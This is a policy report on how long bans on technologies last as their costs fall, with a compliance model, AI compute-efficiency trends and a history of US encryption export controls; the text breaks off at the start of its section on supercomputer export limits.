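# How Long Bans on AI and Other Technical Capabilities Last as Costs Fall

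## What counts as a ban on a capability, and when has it ended?

A ban on a technical capability forbids people from doing something they already know how to do. Governments have banned companies from exporting strong encryption, hobbyists from flying drones out of their sight, police forces from using facial recognition, and doctors from starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. Since 2023, a few have also banned particular AI systems or uses of AI. Many of these bans began while the technology was expensive or scarce, and this report is about what happened to them as it became cheap. People are now proposing similar limits on how far AI systems may act without human approval and how much AI research they may do on their own, so the history of earlier bans is evidence about how long such limits could last.

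A capability ban, as used here, is a rule that forbids people to build, hold, export or use something technically feasible. In *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us*, Packin and Jabotinsky (2024) generally use "ban" only for prohibitions that a government imposes by legislation or executive order. That definition is too narrow for these cases, because professions and companies also forbid things that their members could do.

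The word "ban" is also too broad. Blocher (2019), in *Bans*, a study of how American courts use the term, points out that a driver's-license requirement is a ban on driving without a license. Completeness doesn't distinguish bans from other rules either, because a rule can have exceptions and still be called a ban. The District of Columbia's handgun law, which most people called a ban, exempted law enforcement officers, dealers and recreational users. Keller and Appelman (2026), in *An anatomy of digital technology bans*, likewise find that bans on digital technologies are rarely complete.

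A more practical test is whether an ordinary applicant can get permission by meeting stated conditions. If so, the rule is a licence requirement rather than a ban. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, contrasts Italy, which banned nuclear power outright, with the United States, which kept licensing plants under safety oversight that Korzekwa estimates raised construction costs tenfold. A licence that expensive can have much of the same effect as a ban.

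A moratorium is a ban intended to be temporary, with or without a fixed end date. Italy's data protection authority imposed one in March 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT over breaches of European privacy law, and lifted it weeks later. A threshold is a number above which a rule applies. Blocher gives the example of Connecticut, which classes a semiautomatic centerfire rifle with a fixed magazine as an assault weapon if the magazine can hold more than ten rounds. Regulators have also set thresholds for the length of encryption keys and the power of computers.

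Timing a ban also requires settling exactly what it forbids. In January 2023 New York City's Education Department banned ChatGPT on its schools' devices and networks. Students with a phone and a home connection could still use it. The rule may have worked well at keeping chatbots off school networks, but it can hardly have kept them out of schoolwork. Lawyers call this the denominator problem, and it recurs with every technology that has more than one use.

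### The ways a ban ends

- Repeal. The body that made the rule withdraws it, as New York's Education Department announced it would do in May 2023, four months after its ban began. The timing can owe little to the technology. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015) describes a dataset of major repeals by the US Congress from 1877 to 2012, in which repeals come in spikes, when the majority party is ideologically unified and has returned to power after a long stint in the minority.
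- A court ruling, which has much the same effect. Courts stopped the Trump administration's planned 2020 ban on the video app TikTok before it took effect.
- Expiry. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, does its work.
- Growing exceptions. Legislators or regulators add permitted uses until these cover most of what people wanted to do in the first place.
- Non-enforcement. The rule stays, and the police, inspectors or prosecutors stop acting on it.
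- Evasion. People get the forbidden thing from abroad, build it themselves, or hide what they are doing, and enforcement cannot keep up.
- A threshold overtaken by ordinary products. Once shops sell goods that exceed the number, officials must raise it or treat ordinary customers as suspects.

A ban that ends by repeal, court ruling or expiry has a recorded end date. If exceptions or evasion gradually make it ineffective instead, two careful historians could place its end decades apart.

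### Legal life and effective life

How long a ban lasts can be measured in two ways. Its legal life runs from the day it takes effect until it is repealed, expires or is replaced by rules that permit the activity. Its effective life is the time during which it prevents most of the forbidden activity, which can be shorter or longer than its legal life.

In the familiar case, a ban remains law after it has stopped working. In August 2022 the US Treasury blacklisted Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments, making it illegal for Americans to use. The service is self-running code with no office to close, and Packin and Jabotinsky cite a report that it processed more than $2 million in transactions the next day. However, the ban's effective life depends on how far use fell, which one day's total does not show. Some groups may also evade a ban more than others. *The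 partisan effects of social media bans*, a study of Brazil's 2024 ban on the platform X, found that conservative users not aligned with the government were more likely to get around it. Some of the resulting partisan sorting persisted after the ban ended, so a ban's effects on behaviour, including unintended ones, can outlast its repeal.

Conversely, people may obey a ban that does not exist. Inventors and investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Matthijs Maas, who reports the case in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts it as a delay caused by uncertainty about the law. By the definitions above, the supposed ban had an effective life of centuries and a legal life of zero.

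A ban's long legal life is also weak evidence that it is unusual, because laws in general last. In *How long do policy changes matter* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared state policies that barely passed with those that barely failed, using more than 800 policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. Just under 80% of the narrow winners were in place a century later, against just under 40% of the narrow losers, many of which had passed at a later attempt. The hundred-year figures can draw only on votes from the early twentieth century, and the sample covers state policies of every sort, so it is a rough yardstick for technology bans. Still, if four in five narrowly passed policies survive that long, it is not unusual for a ban to stand for thirty years. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies persist mainly because people stop thinking about them after the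 vote, and that technology may make some of them obsolete before politics removes them.

### Kelly's survey of prohibitions

The best-known attempt to measure how long technology bans last is *The Futility of Prohibition*, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly published on his blog, The Technium, in 2006. Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of the previous thousand years, defined as an official injunction against a specific technology at the level of a culture, religious group or nation. He found about 40. A handful lasted a century or more: one century for guns in Japan under the shoguns, two for silk reeling in Italy, and three for ocean-going exploration ships in Ming China. Few others lasted nearly as long. Kelly plotted each ban's duration against the year it started, found that more recent bans were shorter, and concluded that prohibitions are in effect postponements, and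 increasingly short ones. He later repeated the argument in a book. According to Collins's summary in *Kelly's What Technology Wants*, Kelly argues that prohibitions are usually gone within the next technological cycle.

The problem is that the chart includes only prohibitions that had ended by 2006. A ban that began in 1706 could appear even if it lasted 300 years, but one that began in 1990 could appear only if it lasted 16 years or less, and one that began in 2000 only if it lasted six or less. The longest duration the chart could show therefore fell by one year for each later start year, so its upper right-hand corner had to be empty however long recent bans last.

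Counting only bans that have ended can make durations appear to fall when they haven't. Suppose that half of all bans last ten years and half last fifty, and that this has never changed. On a chart of ended bans drawn in 2006, those begun before 1956 average thirty years. Those begun between 1957 and 1996 average ten, because the fifty-year bans among them are still running and so are left out. The average appears to fall by two thirds.

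Epidemiologists call this problem right truncation. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, illustrate it with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in that sample only if they died within 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within five. The later group will therefore show a shorter average time to death even if the disease has not changed. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* reports that the distortion is small for early cases and serious for recent ones, so it is a particular concern when studying start dates, as Kelly did.

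Kelly may still be right that bans have become shorter. The early part of his chart is nearly free of the bias, but the recent part cannot show whether they have. Because the chart includes only bans that ended, it is also poor evidence that bans in general end. Kelly's other argument, that a technology banned in one place will thrive in another, does not depend on the chart and needs separate testing. He acknowledged that the durations do not settle whether bans worked while they lasted, which he called a much harder question.

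### How to count bans that have not ended

The remedy is to include the bans that are still in force. Their final length is unknown because they have not ended, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Leaving those patients out makes survival look too short, and so does treating their time in the study as a full lifespan.

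Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It starts with a survival share of 1 and changes only at the ages at which some ban ended. At each such age *t*, one counts the bans in force and under observation just before it, *n*, and the bans that ended at it, *d*. Then:

S(*t*) = S(previous) × (1 − *d*/*n*)

Take six imaginary bans. Three ended, after 3, 8 and 20 years. Three are still in force, at ages 5, 10 and 30.

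| Age at which a ban ended | In force just before | Ended | Share surviving past that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 8 years | 4 | 1 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 20 years | 2 | 1 | 63% × 1/2 = 31% |

The ban that is now five years old counts in the first row because it survived its third year, but it drops out of the later rows because nobody yet knows whether it will survive its eighth. The three finished bans alone would give a median of eight years, with none lasting beyond twenty. Including the ongoing bans raises the estimated median to twenty years, with nearly a third lasting longer. The last row is based on only two bans, though, and estimates at high ages are usually this uncertain.

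Bans fit the method's assumptions poorly. The method assumes that bans end independently of one another, but cities copy their neighbours and one court ruling can invalidate a dozen ordinances. It also assumes that bans researchers lose track of have the same prospects as those they can still follow, but a ban that drops out of view because nobody mentions it any more is probably one that nobody enforces. Clark and colleagues stress that researchers must first define the event that ends the count. That is easy for a ban's legal life, but for its effective life they must first decide how much of the forbidden activity would have happened without the ban.

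With those caveats, the method can be used to test Kelly's trend fairly by splitting the bans by start date, including those still in force, and comparing the two curves.

### Lists of technologies that people left alone

Other researchers have instead collected cases in which people held back. Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it, but his candidate cases also include long delays that nobody decided on. One is the flying shuttle, which reached weaving only in 1733, after some five thousand years in which nobody seems to have thought of it. Another is a Soviet forerunner of the internet that a committee cancelled. He argues that historians and the public underrate restraint because failures of arms control are easier to remember than machines that nobody built.

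Few of these cases are bans. Maas gives six causes of delay, and only one is government policy. The others include local taste, bureaucratic infighting and investment that had already gone elsewhere. His example of a government ban is the Tokugawa shogunate's ban on firearms, which he says lasted 250 years, while Kelly says it lasted a century. Precise averages are of little use when two surveys differ this much on one of their most famous cases.

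Maas calls his essay a work in progress and says that the motives of the actors on his list are hard to recover. He grants that some gave up a technology because they thought it would not work or would cost too much. He also warns that AI lacks several features that seem to have helped restraint in the past, so the history offers no blueprint for AI.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, uses narrower criteria. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group looks for cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. Technologies passed up because of cost or technical failure do not qualify. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then choose promising ones and ask the same questions about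 each.

Jeffrey Heninger has completed case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates resistance to challenge trials from 1974 and to nuclear power from 1964, 1987 or 2011, depending on the country. It lists resistance to all three as continuing to the present. Kelly's chart would have left all three out. The line between banning and discouraging is also unclear in these cases. There is no general prohibition on challenge trials, but ethics boards have kept them rare. By Korzekwa's count, researchers still ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018.

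Korzekwa says that his summary of the project sounds more confident than he is. His largest doubt is about how strong the temptation was. A faster COVID-19 vaccine would have been extremely valuable to society, but it is unclear how much of that value Pfizer or Moderna could have captured as profit, and a firm resists little temptation when it gives up a benefit that would have gone to other people.

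Neither list, Maas's included, can be used to measure how often restraint succeeds, because both include only cases where somebody held back, just as Kelly's chart included only bans that had ended. Measuring that would require a list of every ban that some set of governments adopted in a given period, with each ban tracked regardless of outcome.

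## How do falling costs weaken a ban?

Many bans begin while the forbidden thing is expensive. Few people can afford to break the ban at that stage, so officials have few people to watch. As costs fall, more people can break the ban, and more would gain from its repeal. If the ban sets a numerical threshold, that number also stops matching the danger its drafters had in mind.

The number of people able to break a ban matters even if nearly all of them are law-abiding. Suppose each has a 1% chance of breaking it in a given year. If ten people are able to, there is a 90% chance that nobody does. If a thousand are, the chance that nobody does is less than one in ten thousand. How much this matters depends on the ban. A city can tolerate a few hobbyists flying drones beyond where they can see them, but a single person who releases an engineered virus defeats the purpose of a ban on making such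 viruses.

Falling costs also make a ban more burdensome. A ban on something that only three companies can afford places no burden on anyone else. Once the thing is cheap, people who would have used it harmlessly start to notice the ban. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) warn in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that restrictions on AI capabilities can reduce legitimate use by more than they reduce misuse, and that trade-off gets worse as the number of legitimate users grows. If Freitas-Groff is right that policies last because people stop thinking about them, bans on things that keep getting cheaper should be less durable than most.

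Drafters usually set thresholds in physical units, such as key length or operations per second, because inspectors can measure them. As hardware gets cheaper, ordinary products exceed the threshold, as happened with encryption and fast computers. Better methods cause the opposite failure by letting people do the dangerous thing with less of whatever the threshold measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI trained the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little over a quarter as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index of capabilities, compared with 126 for GPT-4. A rule covering only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would apply to GPT-4 but miss the more capable Kimi K2.5.

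### A simple model of compliance

Suppose an actor would gain a benefit *B* from doing the forbidden thing and would have to spend *C* to do it. Officials detect violations with probability *p* and impose a penalty *F* on the violators they catch. An actor who cares only about money complies as long as

*B* < *C* + *pF*

Suppose *B* is $1 million, *p* is 10% and *F* is $2 million, which makes the expected penalty $200,000. *C* starts at $5 million and halves every year. The actor stops complying once *C* falls below $800,000, after about 2.6 years. Tripling the expected penalty to $600,000 lowers that threshold to $400,000, which *C* reaches exactly one year later.

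More generally, if *C* starts at *C*₀ and halves every *h* years, compliance lasts

*T* = *h* × log₂(*C*₀ / (*B* − *pF*))

Each time the gap between *B* and *pF* halves, the ban lasts *h* years longer. Tripling the penalty halved the gap, from $800,000 to $400,000. Raising the expected penalty by a further $200,000 would halve it again and add another year. At an expected penalty of $1 million, the gap closes and the actor complies however cheap the technology gets. If the chance of detection is 10%, an expected penalty that large requires a fine of $10 million.

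A norm can have the same effect. If the actor would pay $800,000 to avoid losing colleagues' respect, that sum adds to the expected penalty and doesn't shrink as the technology improves. Once *C* is close to zero, the ban survives only if the expected penalty and the norm together outweigh *B*.

For the first 2.3 of those 2.6 years, though, the ban prevents nothing, because *C* is still above $1 million and the actor would lose money by going ahead even if it were legal. The ban changes the actor's behaviour only during the next four months, or sixteen months with the tripled penalty. Crediting the original ban with all 2.6 years would overstate its effect about eightfold. Once *C* is below $1 million, the actor also has a growing reason to want repeal. By year five *C* is about $156,000, so an actor who still complies is giving up more than $840,000.

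### How cheaper computing spreads AI capabilities

The model holds *B* fixed, but in AI the benefit of breaking a ban can rise while the cost falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this with two functions. *H* converts dollars into computing operations and depends on hardware, while *A* converts operations into model performance and depends on algorithms. An investment of *i* dollars yields performance *A*(*H*(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, so the same investment yields better performance, and a given level of performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

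This improvement has an access effect: more people can reach a given level of performance because it takes less money. It also has a performance effect: a given sum of money achieves more. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both with a hypothetical capability X. At first nobody can train a model that has X. As efficiency improves, a large AI company can, then a smaller company, and eventually an individual. By then the large company's models are well beyond X, and it may have discovered other dangerous capabilities. In the compliance model, the access effect lowers *C* for everyone, and the performance effect raises *B* for those with the most to spend.

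A government that banned X would therefore deal with a few large companies at first and have some time before X spread. Pilz and colleagues want governments and developers to use that time to prepare, for example by building defensive tools with the leaders' better models. They warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be easier than defence. The leaders also lose their advantage where performance reaches a ceiling. Software passed 99% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits in the early 2000s, which leaves leaders little room to do better. Some worrying capabilities also don't need a large budget. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, used about a thousandth as much training compute as GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

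The basic version of this account assumes everyone's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better methods, and people use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues questioned all three assumptions, and later researchers have quantified them. Leading developers' spending has grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year and their training compute fivefold.

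Better methods also seem to help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer ways of building language models. Together, the innovations it tested cut the compute needed to match the performance of a model trained with 10¹⁵ operations, tiny by current standards, about eightfold. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the reduction is more than 20,000-fold. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, notes that the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude, so the exact figure deserves little trust. If the pattern holds, though, the access effect is much weaker for an individual than for a mid-sized company.

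In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't keep up with them. Ho also examines copying a stronger model by training on its outputs, often called distillation. This may cut the compute required several-fold, but it works poorly for very small models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 80% on a mathematics competition test. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. But a company that wants a forbidden capability only has to reach the forbidden level, not catch the leaders, and copying lets it get there sooner.

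*C* falls most abruptly when a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Everyone else's cost then drops from the price of training such a model to the price of running it.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Of the factors that make AI cheaper, hardware improves the slowest. Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought per dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. Almost all of that growth came after mid-2024, when performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

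Training efficiency improves faster, but estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of ninefold for the most efficient models, with a range from three to forty. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance of a figure between two and fifty. The highest estimate is Aaron Scher's 16- to 60-fold, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), where the best-known earlier study had found threefold. Scher's paper was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI. If Ho's best guess is right, the dollar cost of training a model to a given capability would fall about 15-fold a year once hardware gains are included.

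*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of using a model fell five- to tenfold a year at a fixed level of performance on science, mathematics and programming tests. It attributes about threefold to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because those models were bigger and did more reasoning per question. Pilz and colleagues would expect roughly this combination of falling prices for a given capability and rising costs at the frontier.

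Open-weight models now catch up with the best closed models within months. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both solved reliably. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

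The table applies some of these rates to the imaginary ban above, changing only how fast *C* falls.

| Yearly fall in *C* | Compliance ends after | Tripling the penalty adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49-fold (AI chips alone) | 4.6 years | 21 months |
| 2-fold (the original example) | 2.6 years | 12 months |
| 3-fold (older estimate of training efficiency) | 1.7 years | 8 months |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10 months | 4 months |
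| 60-fold (Scher's highest figure) | 5 months | 2 months |

In the last two rows, a tripled penalty adds less time than a legislature usually needs to enact one.

### Why the estimates differ so widely

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. That is the relevant rate for a ban on a known capability, but it differs from the rate at which the leaders improve. Analysts also have to decide how to treat distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger model's outputs. They usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model. That makes sense if the violator can download or query the larger model, but exaggerates progress if not.

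How fast prices fall also depends heavily on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of scores on a science test, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest band. Epoch AI had earlier found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the performance milestone. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest of those declines were also the most recent, so they may not last.

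Companies charge for the use of AI models by the token, a small unit of text. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices per token halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which is less than a twofold fall each year. The price of a fixed capability has fallen faster, because an economy model in 2026 is far better than one from 2023. But reasoning models use more tokens per task, so the fall in token prices can overstate the fall in the cost of a task. Gundlach and colleagues priced whole tests instead of tokens, and give this as one reason why their figures are lower than Epoch's.

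The data are also thin, since companies rarely publish their training compute. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. At that monthly rate, efficiency would improve 5¹²-fold, or 244 million-fold, in a year. Ho also concedes that the threefold estimate, from a paper Ho co-wrote, relied on the assumption that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Ho says this could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

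Finally, developers can tune models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the open-weight lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The shorter estimates may therefore understate how far behind open-weight models are. But even if the lag were ten months, a ban that relied on it would work for less than a year.

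### When cost is not the main obstacle

People often refrain for reasons other than cost, such as a lack of skill. Training a large model is a hard engineering problem, and Pilz and colleagues accept that computing power without skilled researchers doesn't guarantee a capable model. Such researchers are expensive, with Ho putting junior pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year. Using a model takes much less skill. AISI tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks ranging from beginner level to those that typically require ten years' experience, and it matched the best closed models of four months earlier at every level. For some purposes, then, AI lowers the cost of skill as well.

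Materials are a firmer constraint. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a new toxin's design is dangerous only if someone can produce and distribute the toxin, and that export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention focus more on chemicals and their precursors than on information. In the compliance model, if the actor in the example also needed $500,000 of materials whose price never fell, compliance would last about four years instead of 2.6. If the materials cost $900,000, compliance would never end.

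The effect of falling costs also depends on demand and liability. A ban on something that few people want needs little enforcement at any price. Human challenge trials may be an example, if Korzekwa's doubts about their profitability are right. Fines deter less as a technology spreads from large companies to individuals, because a court can seize a company's assets, while a person with no savings may have little to lose. The objection is right that cheapness doesn't always end a ban. It does where cost was the main thing holding people back, although drafters can sometimes find another input to control.

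Detection can get cheaper too. Social media platforms already use software to compare uploads with digital fingerprints of prohibited images, which would be impractical by hand. In the example, raising *p* from 10% to 50% would sustain the ban indefinitely without increasing the fine. Detection of this kind works best when violators have to make their work public. Detecting banned AI training, however, depends partly on the training being expensive. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that inspectors could verify a limit because AI chips are costly and specialised and frontier training needs thousands of them. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that if training efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's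 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors then have to watch many more sites, including smaller ones, or *p* falls along with *C*. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Even that would not reach someone running a downloaded model on a private computer. If that person has a 1% chance of being caught and stands to gain $1 million, the fine has to be at least $100 million to deter them.

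## What happened to export controls on encryption and fast computers?

In 1991 a free program for strong encryption appeared on the internet. From then on, it cost almost nothing to break the US ban on exporting strong encryption, but the ban stayed in place for almost nine more years. Fast computers became cheap more gradually, and the government responded by raising its export limit about a thousandfold in ten years. Current US controls on AI chips use the same kind of limit.

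### Why US law treated encryption as a weapon

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, American companies need a licence from the State Department to export anything on the US Munitions List. Encryption was on that list, alongside items that were "inherently military in character", according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The department would approve exports to some customers, such as foreign banks. It generally refused licences for strong encryption in software sold to the general public, so the licence requirement amounted to a ban on exporting those products.

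Officials judged the strength of encryption largely by key length. An encryption program scrambles a message using a key, which is a string of binary digits, or bits. Someone who knows the method but not the key can try every possible key until one produces readable text. Each added bit doubles the work, because every existing key can now end in either 0 or 1. A key of *n* bits therefore has 2ⁿ possible values:

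- 40 bits: 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion keys
- 56 bits: 2⁵⁶, or about 72,000 trillion keys
- Ratio: 2¹⁶ = 65,536

A home computer in 2004 could test about a million keys a second. At that speed, it would take 13 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,280 years to try every 56-bit key. Encrypting a message with a longer key takes almost no extra time or money, so strong encryption was never expensive in the way that fast computers were.

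According to the trade paper Computerwoche, the US government agreed in 1992 to quickly approve exports of software that used keys of up to 40 bits, and this remained the usual limit until 1996. Netscape, the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, came in a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Many Americans used the 40-bit version anyway, because they had to prove where they lived to get the stronger one.

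### PGP, the Clipper chip and the courts

The free program was PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy, which the programmer Phil Zimmermann released in June 1991 for encrypting emails and files. It soon spread abroad. In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. By then MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code as a book. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so anyone abroad could buy a copy and scan the pages. Volunteers in Europe later did this with a newer version.

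In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key while the government held a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could get around the escrow. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to identify the key, but the chip checked that block with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random blocks until one passed, and then make encrypted calls that investigators couldn't read. Few people wanted to buy the chip anyway, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held. The administration had given up on Clipper by 1996.

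Key escrow survived for a few more years under the name "key recovery". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in late 1996, and Commerce eased the rules for products that had key recovery or were going to financial institutions. Companies could also export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery.

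Meanwhile, the controls faced legal challenges. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. The next year, a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publishing it. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The court withdrew that opinion a few months later to let a larger panel rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing took place. Bernstein's victories therefore left no binding appeals ruling. In a similar case, a judge in Washington had sided with the government in 1996.

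### The machine that broke DES

The US government's standard cipher, DES, used 56-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to design and build. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try all 56-bit keys in nine days and all 40-bit keys in 12 seconds. Six months later the same machine, working with about 100,000 volunteers' computers, found another key in 22 hours.

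The exceptions then grew quickly. In 1998 the administration relaxed the rules on 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones for insurers and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. In September 1999 it announced that companies would be able to export encryption of any key length to most customers, and in January 2000 it issued the rules. According to WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*, companies could now sell products of any strength, after a one-time review, to non-government customers everywhere except embargoed countries and those the US listed as supporting terrorism. Counting from the 1976 act, the ban on exporting strong encryption in ordinary products lasted about 24 years.

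### Why the controls ended

Free software alone can't have ended the ban, since PGP and the ban coexisted for almost nine years. PGP was difficult to use, and most people never tried it. The companies that could distribute encryption to millions of people, such as Netscape and Microsoft, had offices and assets in the United States and obeyed the rules. In the compliance model, *C* was close to zero for everyone after 1991, but large software companies faced an expected penalty high enough to make them comply.

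The availability of foreign products mattered more to those companies because they were losing sales. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US in 1999, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. One free Australian program upgraded the Netscape browser from 40-bit to 128-bit encryption. But American companies still dominated browsers and operating systems when the ban ended, so foreign competitors had taken only part of the market.

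Cheap code-breaking made any limit on key length hard to defend. A limit is useful to a government only if its spies can break keys that criminals can't. But each extra bit doubles the work of searching for a key, so an agency that spends a thousand times as much as a criminal gang can break keys only about ten bits longer (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Even a well-chosen limit would have had to fall within that narrow range. Officials would also have had to raise it by one bit about every 18 months as computers improved, so no bank would have wanted to rely on keys of the permitted length for ten years.

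It is harder to judge how much the courts mattered. The administration announced in September 1999 that it would relax the controls, while it was still fighting the appeals ruling, and it had an obvious interest in avoiding a Supreme Court decision. But Bernstein's case was about publishing source code, and it didn't establish a right to sell finished browsers abroad, which was what the industry wanted most.

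Commercial demand seems to have been the strongest cause. Exceptions went first to banks, then to insurers and subsidiaries, and finally to retail customers, roughly the order in which businesses could show a need for them. By 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to lift the controls. The other causes weakened the case for keeping them, since officials could no longer argue that the ban kept strong encryption away from anyone determined to have it.

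### The case that the controls worked

Intelligence agencies could reply that they only wanted ordinary traffic to remain readable, and most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. By that measure, the ban worked well until 2000. Browsers sold outside North America had weak encryption throughout the 1990s, and both Netscape and Microsoft offered 128-bit versions worldwide within months of the rule change. The timing is good evidence that the ban had kept them from doing so sooner.

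The controls don't explain all the traffic that went unencrypted. As late as 2016, sixteen years after they ended, most web pages loaded without encryption. Website owners had other reasons not to use it, including the cost of certificates and the extra work for their servers. Among people who did use encryption, the controls delayed strong keys by several years. They had no effect on a determined individual after 1991, but they limited mass-market products until about 2000.

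Some of the damage took longer to appear. To serve foreign customers in the 1990s, programmers had added deliberately weak "export-grade" options to the software that secures web connections, and many servers still accepted them in 2015. In March of that year, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server altered the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The server sent one, and a bug in many browsers made them accept it. These were 512-bit keys of a different type, which an attacker breaks by factoring a large number instead of trying every key. By 2015 that took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of secure websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable at first. In May a second team disclosed Logjam, which exploited a similar export-grade option and affected about 8% of the million most popular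 sites. The rule requiring weak keys had ended fifteen years earlier, but Americans were as exposed to these attacks as anyone else.

Some controls on encryption remain. The Commerce Department still lists products with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits, which now include practically every phone and browser. A broad exception lets companies export nearly all of these products after a classification step or an annual report. Companies still need licences to export to embargoed countries and to sell some specialised products to foreign governments. Military encryption equipment remains on the Munitions List.

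### How the limit on fast computers rose a thousandfold

During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. Supercomputers were easy to control because there were few of them and American companies made nearly all of them. Japan was the main competitor, and in 1984 it agreed with the United States to coordinate their sales. Officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, and required a licence to export computers above a certain speed.

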